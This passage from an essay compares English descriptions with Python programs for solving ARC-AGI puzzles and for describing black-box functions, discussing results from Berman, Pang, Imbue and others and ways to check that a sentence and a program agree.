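Eric Pang's system allows a closer comparison because it also used Grok-4 and, according to ARC Prize (2025), the same kind of refinement loop as Berman's, but in Python. It solved 77.1% of the original puzzles and 26.0% of ARC-AGI-2. Berman's English version scored 2.5 and 3.4 points higher. On the original test set of about 100 puzzles, that is a difference of two or three puzzles, and Berman's system cost $8.42 per puzzle there, compared with $2.56 for Pang's. The systems also differed in that Pang's reused programs from earlier puzzles, so it is unclear whether using English produced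 Berman's small lead.

English instructions also need a model that can follow them. Trelis asserts in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that Berman's method isn't possible with models weaker than Grok-4. This is plausible, since Qiu and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 often proposed a correct rule and then failed to apply it.

### A direct comparison from 2026

In February 2026, the AI company Imbue combined prose and code in one system. *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a search that evolves Python programs, in which the language model states the rule in English before writing each program. Imbue's researchers suspect that this helps because the puzzles are visual and people usually describe what they see in words.

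One attempt to evolve English rules without code gave no significant improvement and greatly increased the cost. Checking English rules is expensive because, in a system like Berman's, a model has to apply each set of instructions to every example. A puzzle usually has two to five examples, so checking 40 sets takes 80 to 200 model calls, while running 40 Python programs costs almost nothing.

Imbue gives no figures for the English-only version, so its comparison is weaker evidence than a published experiment would be. But it is the only comparison from 2026 of both forms under otherwise similar conditions, and it doesn't support replacing code with English.

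The system that wrote English first and Python second solved 95.1% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 88.1% on its own. At about the same time, Confluence Labs reported a score of 97.9%, also using programs written by language models. Berman's worry that Python couldn't express these rules now looks mistaken, or at least out of date. Some of the progress may come from familiarity with the puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of the colours without being told what the numbers meant, which suggests that it had seen ARC puzzles in training.

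One of Imbue's puzzles shows how code can still be too specific. In all three examples, a red line divides the grid, with a pattern to its left. Among the new grids, one has a yellow line that doesn't reach all the way down, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for red cells fits every example but fails on these new ones. The phrase "the dividing line" applies to all the grids because it doesn't mention colour.

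Imbue deals with this by scoring each program on more than its fit to the examples. Fit counts for 90% of the score, a language model's judgement of how well the program would work on the new grids counts for 7%, and being short with few fixed numbers or colours counts for 3%. A black-box investigator has a better option, because it can run the target function on a grid with a green line and see what happens.

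### What each form is good for

Code is the natural choice for most numeric functions and operations on strings. The constants in a formula and the order of steps can change the output, and prose would have to become almost as formal as code to convey them. A program is also the only practical choice for replacing part of a system or comparing the description with the system on millions of inputs.

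Prose suits functions that depend on the meaning of words, such as a neuron that responds to road transport. It is also better for reporting what the investigator doesn't know. "The output falls from 9.7 to 0.7 somewhere between 4 and 8, and I have not determined the shape of the curve" is a useful description that a program can't easily express, except in a comment.

Many functions have parts of both kinds. Li and colleagues suggest writing programs whose basic steps are learned by a network instead of written as rules, which would let code handle the structure and the network handle perception. The capitals function with an exception for South America could look like this:

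```python
def capital(country):
    if country in SOUTH_AMERICA:
        return "undefined"
    return ask(f"What is the capital of {country}?")
```

Here `SOUTH_AMERICA` is a list of 12 countries, and `ask` calls a language model. A reader can see the exception and check which countries it covers. This works well because the model supplies the facts, which people already understand without explanation. The road transport program instead leaves the borderline cases to the model, and these are the hardest to predict.

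Combining code and prose can also help the search. Imbue's system states a rule in words before coding it, and SYNTRA uses a language model to choose between the outputs of rival programs. Li and colleagues found a similar benefit in training data. They made up puzzles by having GPT-4o-mini turn English descriptions into code. When the stronger GPT-4 wrote the descriptions instead of GPT-4o-mini, the program-writing model solved 18.8% of the test puzzles, up from 11.1%. Direct prediction improved by less than two points.

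An investigator that produces both a sentence and a program should check that they agree. One way would be to give the sentence to a second model, have it write its own program without seeing the first, and run both programs on many inputs. If the outputs differ, the sentence is vague or wrong, or one of the programs contains a mistake. Running the target function on the same input would help to show which. Agreement between the sentence and the program is much weaker evidence, because both can contain the same mistake. GPT-4's sentence and program for the hyperbolic tangent, for example, both wrongly placed the drop between -6 and 0.
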